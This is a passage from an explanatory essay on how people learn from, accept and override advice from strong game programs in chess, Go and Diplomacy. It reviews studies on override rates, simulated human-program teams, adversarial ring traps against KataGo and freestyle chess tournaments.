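Neither study contradicts the evidence that professional Go players improved after 2017. The chess students without the button also learned from a program, and they improved a great deal. Professionals use programs in much the same way, playing their official games alone and finding out afterwards what they missed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a program that replaces the opponent, like the chess computers of the 1980s, and one that replaces the learner's own work. The ban on computers in chess contests helps maintain that distinction, because a player who has relied on the program in training will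 do worse in the next tournament.

Professionals could also improve without working out every move themselves. Much of their improvement was in openings, and a professional who looks up the best move in a common corner sequence can use it for years. But a chess student who looks up a move in the middle of a training game will probably never see that position again, and has lost a chance to practise finding such moves.

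The Lichess study is too short to detect improvement as slow as the professionals'. Players who reached 50 games took an average of 53 days. Go professionals improved by only about 0.07 percentage points of win rate per move in that time, at the pace Choi and colleagues measured. The two studies use different measures, but a change that small would be hard to detect in anyone, and professionals study far more than people who request seven or eight analyses.

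Self-selection is also less of a problem in the evidence from professionals. In the Lichess data, the players who used the program most chose to do so, whereas the Korean professionals who fell behind had lost access because of military service, not lack of motivation.

Professionals are presumably more motivated than amateurs, which may help them use programs well. But motivation probably matters less than using the program after the game, because in the chess experiment even the most motivated students learned less when they could look up the answer during play.

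## How often players reject a program's move

The chess students who could look up the best move did so more often as their course went on. But they had asked for help, so they were probably inclined to take it. A program's advice can also contradict a move the player has already worked out and likes. It is hard to establish how often players then keep their own move, partly because researchers count rejections differently.

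### Agreement, acceptance and override

Suppose a player chooses a move in each of 100 positions, then sees the program's choice and decides again. The two moves are the same in 60 positions. In the other 40, the player switches to the program's move 30 times and keeps their own 10 times. The final agreement rate is 90%. But a player can only override the program when it disagrees with their first choice, so the override rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

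The acceptance rate depends on what the researchers count, so the same behaviour can give three different figures. The player's final move matched the program's advice in 90% of all cases. When the advice contradicted the player's first idea, the player accepted it 75% of the time. Those changes of move made up 30% of all cases.

Agreement can also be high when people reject most of the advice that contradicts them. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports an experiment with a visual task in which advice contradicted people's first choice in 36% of trials. People switched in 30% of those trials, an override rate of about 70%. Assuming they kept the first choices that the advice supported, about 75% of their final choices matched the advice.

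Chess players often agree with a strong program without seeing its advice. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that one strong version of Leela picked the same move as amateurs about 40% of the time, whether the amateurs were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. If these players had seen Leela's move every time and ignored it, they would still have seemed to follow about 40% of the advice. Shin Jin-seo's reported agreement rate of 37.5% also comes from unaided play, so it doesn't measure how often he rejects advice.

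When researchers have no record of a player's first choice, they can estimate acceptance by comparing people who got advice with people who didn't, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. If 40% of unaided players choose a different move from the program's and only 10% of advised players do, the advice reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. The paper sets the rate to zero when every unaided player already agreed with the AI. This lowers the average by counting those cases as complete rejection, even though there was nothing to reject.

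### Right and wrong advice

A high override rate is good if the advice is bad, so researchers usually distinguish four cases. The names used here come from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Appropriate acceptance | Overreliance |
| The person rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

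*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, warns that matching the AI's answer doesn't show how the advice influenced anyone. For example, in the face-matching experiment, people's first judgement agreed with the AI in 89% of cases where the AI was right and 26% of cases where it was wrong. Someone who never looked at the advice would therefore seem to accept 89% of the good advice and reject 74% of the bad, and so seem excellent at telling the two apart.

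People can reject a lot of advice without being good at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), another experiment outside games, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct.

With a superhuman chess or Go program, the right-hand column of the table is nearly empty, because the program's move is very rarely worse than the player's. Almost every harmful decision is therefore a case of underreliance. But many overrides are harmless, because a position often has several moves of about equal value. A useful study would report both how many overrides there were and how much they reduced the player's chance of winning.

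### PHOLUS, an adviser for Diplomacy

The most detailed figures on rejected moves in a board game come from Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power and try to hold more than half of the territories called supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate but are not bound by their promises. They then secretly write down their moves and reveal them all at once.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) introduces PHOLUS, an adviser built on CICERO, a program from Meta that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary language. PHOLUS shows CICERO's moves and messages to a human player as suggestions instead of submitting them. The researchers ran 12 games with 41 players, who took 1,070 turns in total. Each turn, the software randomly gave each player move advice, message advice, both or neither.

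| | Move advice shown | Accepted | Message advice shown | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

The novices had never played Diplomacy and didn't know its rules, yet on these figures they rejected two-thirds of the moves PHOLUS suggested. The veterans rejected nearly all of them.

Gu and colleagues also compared novices' moves directly with the advice. A player gives an order to each of their armies and fleets, so the researchers calculated the share of a player's orders that also appeared in the advice. At the start of a turn, this share averaged 80%, and all the orders matched in 46% of cases. By the end of the turn, these figures had fallen by 10% and 8%, which would put them at 70% and 38% if the drops are in percentage points.

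Gu and colleagues take the fall as a sign that novices did not follow the advice blindly. It could also have happened without novices rejecting any advice, because PHOLUS recalculated its advice every time the player sent a message. A player who kept the same orders all turn could match the program's suggestion at first but not at the end, because the suggestion had changed.

### Why the acceptance rates are probably too low

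The recalculation also affects the acceptance rates. A player who sends four messages may see five versions of the advice but can submit only one set of orders. Even if they play the last version exactly, they have accepted only one version in five.

Saying that novices "rejected two-thirds of the advice" could be badly misleading, because the paper may count the same recommendation again each time it was recalculated. It reports 333 individual recommended moves for novices, in 134 sets, but 872 pieces of move advice in total, and doesn't explain the difference. If the 872 include every recalculated version of the 333, each recommendation appeared about 2.6 times on average. Novices who accepted every recommendation once would then have an acceptance rate of only 38%, so their actual 32.6% would be close to the maximum. This can't be quite right, because it would mean that novices accepted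 about 85% of the distinct recommendations, when only about 70% of their final orders matched the advice.

Recalculation probably doesn't explain the difference between novices and veterans. If the software gave move advice in half of the 1,070 turns, and novices played 134 of that half, veterans played about 400. Veterans then received about 7.0 pieces of advice per turn and novices 6.5, so both groups had similar numbers of outdated suggestions to ignore. If the same 38% ceiling applied to veterans, their rate of 6.4% would mean they accepted about 17% of distinct recommendations, still far less than novices.

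Rejection is also hard to measure when a player already agrees with the advice. Novices' orders overlapped with the advice by 80% at the start of a turn, so they had no reason to change most of them. In a post-game survey, experienced players also said that the advice often matched their own moves. If the researchers counted a move as accepted only when the player took it from the adviser, a veteran who had independently chosen the same move would appear to have ignored the advice.

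The acceptance rates for messages, 3 to 6%, understate how much of PHOLUS's message advice players used. Gu and colleagues found many messages that nearly copied a suggestion but weren't counted as accepting it. For example, PHOLUS once suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", and the player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?"

### Did the advice help in Diplomacy?

Gu and colleagues used a regression to estimate how advice affected the number of supply centres a player gained or lost in a turn. Turns without advice had a coefficient of about −0.05, equivalent to losing one centre every 20 turns. The coefficient was slightly positive for move advice, highest for move and message advice together, and negative for message advice alone.

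Because the software assigned advice at random, these differences aren't due to better players choosing to get advice. But they are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. A player who gets good advice on one turn may still follow that plan on the next turn, when they have no adviser, which would make the advice look less useful than it was.

The paper concludes that novices with advice can compete with veterans and that reading advice helps even when players don't follow it. The data don't fully support either claim. As described, the regression estimates a single effect of each kind of advice for all players, so it can't show that novices benefited more. The paper also reports that in five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one of these novices was eliminated, whereas three or four of the seven players in a game usually are. If there was one novice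 per game and each had an even chance of surviving, luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 19% of the time.

It is also doubtful whether CICERO is superhuman in the sense used for chess and Go programs. Gu and colleagues call it superhuman, and it won eight of the 12 games. But if the 41 humans each played once and CICERO filled the other 43 of the 84 seats, it would have won about six games if every seat had an equal chance. Some of its opponents were also complete beginners.

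Players had good reasons to reject PHOLUS's advice. It sometimes recommended attacking a power the player wanted as an ally. In one game, Italy's player had captured Warsaw and expected Russia to take it back. PHOLUS suggested sending Russia evasive messages, but the player instead asked Turkey for military support and kept the city.

The rejection rates in Diplomacy are a poor guide to how often people would reject advice in chess or Go. The best move in Diplomacy depends on what six other players are secretly planning and which promises they will keep. A human may judge that better than the program, and Gu and colleagues accept earlier findings that people negotiate better than CICERO. A veteran who rejects 94% of PHOLUS's suggestions could therefore be playing sensibly. In chess and Go, both players can see everything that matters on the board, and a superhuman program judges it better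 than they do, so a chess player who rejected 94% of Stockfish's suggestions would lose games needlessly.

### A cleaner design in Connect Four

In *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice?*, Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024) had participants play ten games of Connect Four. Players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid and try to get four in a row, and all the information is on the board. Participants proposed a move, saw the AI's recommendation and then made their final choice.

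In one study, different groups were given an AI with a low, medium or high amount of training. People with the highly trained AI played better at first but soon stopped improving, because they relied on it uncritically. People with the less trained AIs relied on them too little. Some people saw the AI's recommendations as a simple choice and others saw them as probabilities, but this made no difference.

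People therefore don't seem to have a fixed tendency to reject a program's advice. They can notice that a program is strong and start to defer to it within a few games, which is the opposite of what the veterans did in Diplomacy. Deferring makes sense for someone who only wants to win the current game, even if they learn little from it.

But Connect Four is much simpler than chess. A position has at most seven legal moves, and an adult can learn to play reasonably well in an hour. Participants didn't have years of experience to weigh against the program's recommendations, and such experience may be what leads people to reject them.

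### Expertise and confidence

Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) tested the effect of experience in an online experiment with an AI adviser (*The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*). People who knew more about the task trusted the adviser less, which fits the difference between novices and veterans in Diplomacy.

Experts can adopt fewer of a program's moves than novices just because they already agree with it more often. Suppose a novice agrees with the program in 40 of 100 positions and switches to its move in half of the other 60, while an expert agrees in 80 and switches in half of the other 20. Both override the program in half of their disagreements, but the novice adopts 30 of its moves and the expert only 10. Comparing the two groups therefore requires knowing how often each overrides the program when they disagree, which the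 Diplomacy study doesn't report.

People who feel experienced may also behave differently from people who are good at a task. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, measured both in 529 people who played a repeated dilemma about sharing a restaurant bill. In each round, players ordered either a cheap or an expensive dish, and an adviser called the Dining Guru recommended one on request. Players who said they knew this type of game well followed the adviser less, although they said they trusted it more. They also scored lower, on average, on a test of the game than players who claimed less familiarity. Test scores had no direct effect on whether players followed the advice.

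Most of these players would have done better by deferring to the adviser. They made the best choice 59% of the time, compared with 78% for the accurate version of the adviser and 60% for a version with large deliberate errors.

The study's average adherence of 0.33 probably counts rounds in which players never asked for a recommendation, though. In MeriTalk's *When the Stakes Are High Will People Trust AI*, Schaffer says that two-thirds of the players' decisions disagreed with the AI. But with only two dishes to choose from, someone who ordered at random would match the advice about half the time. It is hard to see how people who did fairly well at the game could have matched it so much less often by rejecting advice they had seen. If the figure does include rounds without a recommendation, the two-thirds mostly measures how often people didn't ask for advice, and the override rate was lower.

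Weaker chess players seem to lose the most by rejecting advice. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* describes an experiment in which high-quality advice could have narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger players but didn't. Players of all levels ignored too much of the advice, and weaker players lost more each time they stuck to their first idea. We would expect this even if everyone were equally stubborn, because a weaker player's own move is usually worse.

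### What reasons add

A player might reject a program's move because it looks wrong and comes with no explanation. Explanations could therefore reduce overrides, but the evidence is mixed. Bayer and colleagues conclude that explanations are vital for experts and probably overrated for novices. Schaffer and colleagues found almost the reverse. A chart of the expected points for each dish raised adherence from about 30% to 40% among the quarter of players who said they were least familiar with the game, and had no detectable effect on the rest.

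These results may be compatible, because Schaffer and colleagues sorted people by how familiar they said they were, and many who claimed familiarity knew little. A real expert can check a reason against what they know, but someone who only feels like an expert may not bother to read it.

*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) tested the effect of giving chess players reasons for moves, but it measured learning rather than whether players accepted the moves. The 60 participants knew the rules but were not experts. On each of three days, they played three short endgames without help, three with help and three more without. Stockfish played the other side perfectly, and participants had ten moves to win from positions that could be won in fewer than five with the best play.

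One group got no help in the middle games, and another saw the best move highlighted. A third group also got a reason for the move, which an algorithm took from Stockfish's evaluation. The evaluation then still had more than 100 handwritten factors, such as how freely the pieces could move. The algorithm put the factors on a common scale, picked those with the most weight and turned them into a sentence. It also warned players, with a reason, if they proposed a move that ranked in the worst third of those available. For the fourth group, the reasons also mentioned captures, checks and imminent checkmates, which weren't among the evaluation's factors.

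When playing without help, only the fourth group did significantly better than the group that had practised alone. It also won significantly more games than the group with highlighted moves, although its individual moves were not significantly better. Highlighting the best move without giving a reason had no detectable benefit, even though participants saw about 54 such moves over the three days. This agrees with the later 12-week experiment, in which students who could look up moves learned less.

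With about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from highlighted moves or from the simpler reasons. The fourth group did not do significantly better than the third, so it isn't clear that the extra reasons made the difference. Those reasons may also have taught a narrow skill. In positions where White can force a win within a few moves, telling beginners that checkmate is near teaches them to look for checkmates, which would help much less in an ordinary game.

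Das and Chernova let players ignore the highlighted move but did not report how often players ignored it. Their method no longer works with the current Stockfish, which has no handwritten factors.

### Advice during full games of chess

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues ran a larger experiment with complete chess games, described in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, 36 of whom held official master titles. In some games, the program showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others it only flagged the moment as critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

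Players who were shown the best move decided quickly and played better on that move, so they evidently accepted much of the advice. On the following moves, they made more mistakes and took longer. The researchers think that advice reduces players' effort and leaves them less prepared for what comes next. The moves themselves could also contribute. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a program's best move assumes equally good moves afterwards, which a human may not find. A player who senses this has a reason to reject the move.

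Alerting expert players that a position was critical, without showing them a move, gave them more than 70% of the benefit they got from seeing the best move. Once alerted, they could apparently find a good move themselves most of the time. This supports the idea that experts adopt fewer of a program's moves partly because they need fewer.

These players seem much more willing to accept advice than those in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*. Timing could explain some of the difference. Players who see the best move while still thinking have no choice to defend, but those who have already committed to a move must admit that theirs was worse. Players in the larger experiment may also have been more receptive because they received advice only at critical moments, when they were probably least sure of themselves. A study could test the timing explanation by showing the same advice before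 and after players had chosen.

### Stakes, and the missing rates for chess and Go

None of these experiments varied the stakes, so they don't show whether people reject less advice when more depends on the result. The Diplomacy players received a $70 gift card per game and up to $29 more for good results. Das and Chernova paid a fixed $12 over three days. MeriTalk's headline was about high stakes, but the study it reported on paid $3. Ordinary chess and Go tournaments have far higher stakes, but they ban programs.

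Figures for how often players reject superhuman advice in chess and Go are very hard to find. Controlled chess studies mostly measure how advice affects play and learning, and there seem to be no controlled studies of rejected advice in Go. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated whether humans and AI complement each other. They list reliance and delegation among the open research areas. Some of the newer work also uses weaker partners. *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* paired people with a version of Maia that plays like a club player rated 1500, which a strong human might be right to overrule often.

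A chess club could make the missing measurement in an afternoon. To estimate an override rate of about 25% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 290 disagreements between player and program. If amateurs choose the program's move 40% of the time without help, 480 positions would produce that many, or 20 positions for each of 24 players. The study would need somewhat more than 24 players, because some people consistently reject the program's move more often than others.

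## When overriding a stronger program could pay

Even a precise override rate wouldn't tell the chess club whether its members reject Stockfish's moves too often. There is a simple argument that the right number of overrides is zero:

1. The program chooses better moves than the human on average.
2. The human can't tell the program's errors from its insights.
3. So each override loses winning chance on average, and the human should always defer.

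A stronger program's advantage over a human comes entirely from positions where they disagree, because neither gains anything when they choose the same move. A player who overrode the program in every disagreement would be playing without it, and would do worse than it does.

A player could be wrong in most disagreements with a stronger program and still gain by overriding it only in the few where their own move is better. The argument for always deferring therefore has to assume that the player can't tell the program's errors from its insights. If that is true, the positions in which they override are like a random sample of all the disagreements, and the average loss applies to them too. If the player can recognise even some of the program's errors, its greater strength alone doesn't show that they should always defer.

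The claim is plausible because errors and insights can look the same to a weaker player. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, looked like a mistake at first.

### Choosing when to override

Suppose a player overrides the program five times in a game. Four of the overrides lower the player's chance of winning by 0.03 each, and one raises it by 0.10. The total change is 0.10 − 4 × 0.03 = −0.02, so the player would have done better to defer throughout. If they had made only the good override and one of the bad ones, they would have gained 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. This improvement would come from choosing better when to override, without any greater skill at finding moves.

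Overriding less often doesn't help by itself. Of the ten possible pairs of the five overrides, the four that include the good one gain 0.07 and the other six lose 0.06. A player who picked a pair at random would lose 0.008 on average.

With these gains and losses, overrides pay if more than 23% of them are right (0.03 / 0.13). If the human's move is better in fewer than 23% of all disagreements, they have to be selective. Let p be the share of disagreements in which the human's move is better, h the share of those in which they override, and f the share of the remaining disagreements in which they override. Overriding pays if

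h / f > 0.3 × (1 − p) / p

| How often the human's move is better (p) | How many times likelier an override must be when the human is right (h/f) |
|---|---|
| 20% of disagreements | 1.2 |
| 5% | 5.7 |
| 1% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 300 |

The player who kept the good override and one of the four bad ones had a ratio of 4. That is enough when the player's move is better than the program's in 20% of disagreements, but at 5% the same judgement would lower the player's chance of winning. As programs improve, always deferring becomes a better policy, even if people can still recognise some of the programs' errors.

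Feeling sure isn't a reliable sign that you should override the program either. In Schaffer and colleagues' restaurant-bill game, the players who said they knew the game well did worse on a test of it.

The usual way of grading moves can't identify good overrides, because a program that grades its own advice will nearly always rate it above the alternative. Researchers need to grade both moves with a much deeper search, or play the game out after each move and compare the results.

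### Simulated teams of Maia and Leela

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, took the second approach. They replaced the human with Maia, the network that predicts human moves, and paired it with Leela. They used the version of Maia for players rated 1900, and neither program searched ahead. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a separate decider chose between their moves when they disagreed. In a real centaur team, the human both proposes moves and decides. Separating these roles let the researchers change the decider while keeping the players the same.

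In the main experiment, each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish 11 at its shallowest search. The researchers deliberately used a weak Leela network, which scored slightly worse than Maia.

| Who chose between the moves | Score | Gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Leela alone) | 0.352 | −0.05 |
| Nobody (Maia alone) | 0.400 | 0 |
| Stockfish 14, shallowest search | 0.478 | 0.08 |
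| Stockfish 14, best result at any depth tested | 0.501 | 0.10 |
| Trained network | 0.544 | 0.14 |
| "Oracle" | 0.799 | 0.40 |

As decider, Stockfish picked whichever of the two proposed moves it rated higher. The trained network chose which player to trust using only the position, not the proposed moves. It learned to do this from training games in which the researchers played out Maia's move and Leela's move separately at each disagreement and recorded the results. The oracle played out both moves against a copy of the actual opponent before choosing, which no real decider could do.

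A decider that chose at random between Maia and Leela scored between the two, so mixing two styles of play isn't enough to produce synergy. The gains came from choosing the right moments to use each player.

Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that knowledge of the players helps a decider more than knowledge of chess. The evidence is only suggestive, since the trained network's lead of about 0.04 over the best Stockfish decider is around two standard errors if the games are independent. However, deeper search barely improved Stockfish's choices. At a depth of 15 it would have scored 0.942 by playing its own moves, but as decider it never got above 0.501. This must be partly because it was often choosing between two poor moves. The researchers also suggest that it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, and so chose moves that Maia and Leela couldn't follow up.

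Their claim that the oracle's score shows "vast headroom for synergy" is much more doubtful. The oracle could pick whichever continuation happened to win, whether or not Leela's move contained any insight. If a player wins 40% of its games, the better of two independent attempts wins 64% of the time, and the best of three wins 78%. That is nearly the oracle's score, and a game contains many disagreements at which the oracle can choose. To test this, the researchers could have given the oracle a second human-like player instead of Leela. If the score stayed near 0.8, most of the headroom would come from knowing how each continuation ends.

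### Stronger programs and human deciders

The main experiment doesn't test the argument for deferring, because the program in the team was no stronger than its human-like partner, Maia. Shoresh and Loewenstein therefore repeated it with the same Maia and three stronger Leela networks. Each network faced an opponent of about its own strength, Stockfish 14 at depth 4, 7 or 10. With the weakest of the three, both the trained network and the Stockfish decider still produced synergy, and Stockfish did better. With the other two, neither decider produced synergy.

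The strongest Leela in these teams was still far below full strength. Stockfish reaches depth 10 in a small fraction of a second, and Leela normally searches too. In Go, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play by a recent KataGo network at 64 searched positions per move. The gains disappeared before Leela reached full strength, so they would probably not return at full strength. A grandmaster would contribute better moves than a 1900-rated Maia, so the gains might last until Leela was somewhat stronger, but the experiment can't show how much stronger.

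A person probably couldn't do the deciding, either. The Stockfish decider was much better at chess than either player in the main experiment, and a human that strong would do better to ignore both and play their own moves. The trained network is a more realistic model because it didn't need to judge the moves, but it learned from a huge number of games with one fixed pair of players against one fixed opponent. Someone who has used the same program for years may know its habits fairly well, but they won't have seen what would have happened after most of the moves they rejected.

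Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for simple rules that a person could apply. When the trained network chose Maia, the team was ahead by an average of 5.5 points of material (a pawn counts as one point). When it chose Leela, the average lead was 1.0. The two sets of positions overlapped heavily, so being ahead is not a reliable sign that the human-like player should be trusted. A simpler decider, trained on a weighted sum of such features, chose the same player every time. A deep network that combined the features in more complicated ways scored 0.47. A human decider would need to sense the right moments, probably without being able to explain how.

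### Programs that adapt to a weaker partner

The Stockfish decider's trouble with follow-up moves suggests changing the program instead of asking the human to correct it. Hamade and colleagues, in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), built chess programs that account for a weaker partner and tested them in two team formats. In the tag team, a random draw before each turn decides which partner moves, and the two can't consult. In hand and brain, the stronger partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weaker one chooses a move with it.

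The weaker partner was always a version of Maia. In the main tests, it was the version trained on games between 1100-rated players. The opposing team paired an identical Maia with an ordinary Leela, which searched 1,500 positions per move and was rated about 3050.

The researchers built three kinds of partner. Tree looks ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations. Expector looks two turns ahead, considers who might move and what Maia would probably play, and uses a strong program to evaluate the outcomes. Attuned is a version of Leela trained further on games in the team formats.

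| Program | Score in tag team | Score in hand and brain | Score alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |

All three programs beat Leela in both team formats, although Leela easily beats each of them in ordinary chess. Tree has no real chance against Leela alone, but its team wins comfortably. Resembling the weaker partner isn't enough, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5% in the tag team and 27.5% in hand and brain.

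In the tag-team games, Expector's moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. In exchange, Expector's Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's partner.

Part of that advantage came from setting traps for the opposing Maia, which has little to do with teamwork, and the rest came from leaving its own partner with easier positions. In hand and brain, Tree's choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than if Maia had chosen freely, but the team still won because its opponents made bigger mistakes. A team that relied on such traps would gain much less if the opposing team had no weak player.

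These programs also depend on a reasonable model of the partner. Those built for a 1900-rated Maia also worked with the 1100-rated version, but those built for the 1100-rated version didn't always work with the 1900-rated one, perhaps because the stronger Maia didn't fall for the traps. Programs built for the general 1900-rated Maia also did well with versions that imitated two particular players, but they didn't adapt to radically different partners.

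None of this is synergy, because the formats force the weaker partner to take part, and a team free to choose would let Leela play every move. But the results do support Narayanan and colleagues' point that a program's best move may not suit a human who has to follow it up.

Suppose a program recommends a sacrifice that gives a winning chance of 0.80 if the player follows it up perfectly, but only 0.45 if this player has to continue without help. A quiet alternative gives 0.65 either way. A player who gets advice for just one move should reject the sacrifice. A centaur player, who can consult the program again on every turn, doesn't have this reason to override it.

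### Blind spots in Go programs

A player can also know in advance that a program misjudges a certain kind of position. The best-documented example comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around an enemy group. KataGo misjudges the fight between the ring and the group inside it, fails to protect the ring and loses the whole ring. Tseng and colleagues report that the adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

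The adversary isn't a good Go player in general, and humans can beat it easily. One of the researchers, an amateur, learned the trap and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

David Wu, KataGo's author, gives a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Connected stones are safe from capture if they enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. Whether an eye is real usually depends on who controls the points diagonally next to it, but that rule of thumb fails when a group loops back on itself. Loops are rare in self-play, so the network learns the ordinary rule and misapplies it to them. These shapes also confuse people at first, but people usually understand them after a few examples.

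Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games have started from such positions. KataGo learned to defend against the original adversary, so researchers trained new adversaries.

| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Win rate of an adversary trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

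The later adversaries use larger rings or different shapes inside them. These variations look minor to a human, but KataGo's training doesn't carry over to them reliably. Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final adversary still won 42% of its games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. They then replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it also lost to a ring trap.

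*ResTNet* (2024) reports that the ring attack's success rate fell from about 70% to 24% against a network that combines KataGo's usual design with transformer layers. But this was tested with an existing adversary, and Tseng and colleagues' defences also looked good until someone trained a new adversary. KataGo itself has since adopted a transformer network. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, promises fewer misreadings of complicated fights but doesn't mention rings. Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved.

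Programs have other known weaknesses besides rings. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website accompanying this research, older programs also misplayed the flying dagger, the joseki that Shin Jin-seo chose for his second game against KataGo. KataGo had extra training on it from hand-made positions. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program, which had no such training, seems to have had the same weakness. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention similar problems in chess, which people can solve by reasoning but which are difficult for superhuman programs.

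### Overriding only where the weakness applies

A known blind spot weakens the claim that humans can't tell a program's errors from its insights, but only for the positions it affects. Suppose that one in 1,000 disagreements with KataGo involves a threatened ring, and that overriding the program raises the player's chance of winning by 0.50 in that case but lowers it by 0.03 in each of the other 999. Over all 1,000 disagreements, a player who overrides only for the ring gains 0.50 expected wins, while one who hears about the blind spot and starts trusting their own judgement everywhere loses 999 × 0.03 − 0.50, or about 29.5.

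The repairs to KataGo also reduce the value of overriding it in ring positions. With a gain of 0.50 when the human is right and a loss of 0.03 when they are wrong, overriding is worthwhile on average if KataGo misjudges more than about 6% of the ring positions where the two disagree. It may now misjudge fewer than that in ordinary games, but an opponent who sets the trap deliberately will look for the shapes it still gets wrong. A player who sees a ring should therefore check whether the ring is safe before overriding KataGo.

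Even a correct override of this kind doesn't guarantee synergy. A human who understood the trap could save KataGo from losing to the original adversary, but could also have beaten that adversary alone. For synergy, the opponent has to be too strong for the human and also able to exploit the program's blind spot, as a professional who had learned the trap would be against an amateur using KataGo. KataGo alone might lose to the trap, and the amateur alone would lose to the professional's ordinary play. Together they might win if the amateur let KataGo choose nearly every move and stepped in only to protect a ring. Nobody seems to have tested such a team.

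## Whether human-program teams have beaten programs alone

Chess players have competed with the help of programs since 1998, so we can study real teams, not just simulated ones, to find out whether a human can improve on a program. But most of the games were played when programs had only just overtaken the best humans, and they came from tournaments rather than controlled experiments.

### Advanced chess and the freestyle tournaments

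Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player could consult a program during the game, in 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue. According to Ciancarini and Pareschi, the program was meant to calculate and check for tactical mistakes, while the human supplied strategic judgement, ideas for moves and long-term plans. Some of the world's top players competed in advanced chess events in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002. Because both players had a program, the games could show who worked best with one, but not whether a human and a program together were stronger than the program alone.

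In freestyle chess, a team could use as many people and programs as it liked. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight large freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008, organised by Computer-Schach und Spiele and known as the PAL/CSS events. Teams played online, and each had 60 to 90 minutes for the game plus 15 to 30 seconds a move.

The 2005 tournament made freestyle chess famous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes Kasparov's account, in which teams of humans and programs beat the strongest machines. Kasparov called the combination of human strategy and computer tactics "overwhelming". Two American amateurs won, ahead of grandmasters with powerful computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into particular positions, which outweighed the grandmasters'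 better understanding of chess. He concluded that a good process for working with programs can matter more than being good at chess.

The amateurs' win is decent evidence for part of that lesson, since it shows that weaker players can beat much stronger ones when everybody has a program. It is worse evidence that the amateurs improved on their programs, because the winner among closely matched teams needs some luck, and we don't know how the amateurs' computers would have scored alone.

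### What else the teams had

To measure what the human adds, we'd need to compare a team and a lone program with the same resources. Freestyle entrants could differ in many other ways, most obviously in their hardware. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that a copy of the program Rybka, playing alone on 32 processors, won the qualifier for the sixth PAL/CSS event. Only a few experienced freestyle players qualified for the final, including three International Masters. This result looks like the opposite of the 2005 one, but it is just as hard to interpret, because few of the human teams probably had comparable hardware.

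Many teams also consulted several programs. Playing a move that two out of three programs rank first is probably a good policy, but a short script could do this without a human. The fair opponent for such a team is therefore the same three programs choosing moves by automatic vote.

Opening preparation is harder to classify. Before a tournament, people can build a database of opening moves that lead to positions their opponents' programs misjudge. This human contribution may be large, but a program could use the same database while playing alone, so a win that relies on it doesn't show that the human helped during the game.

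All entrants in a tournament have the same time limit, although a human may use the time better by giving the program longer in a critical position. Comparisons between tournaments are less fair, because one may allow twice as long per move as another.

### Regan's comparison of freestyle and program-only games

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, made the largest comparison of freestyle teams with lone programs. He graded their moves, which let him use games from events where teams and programs never played each other.

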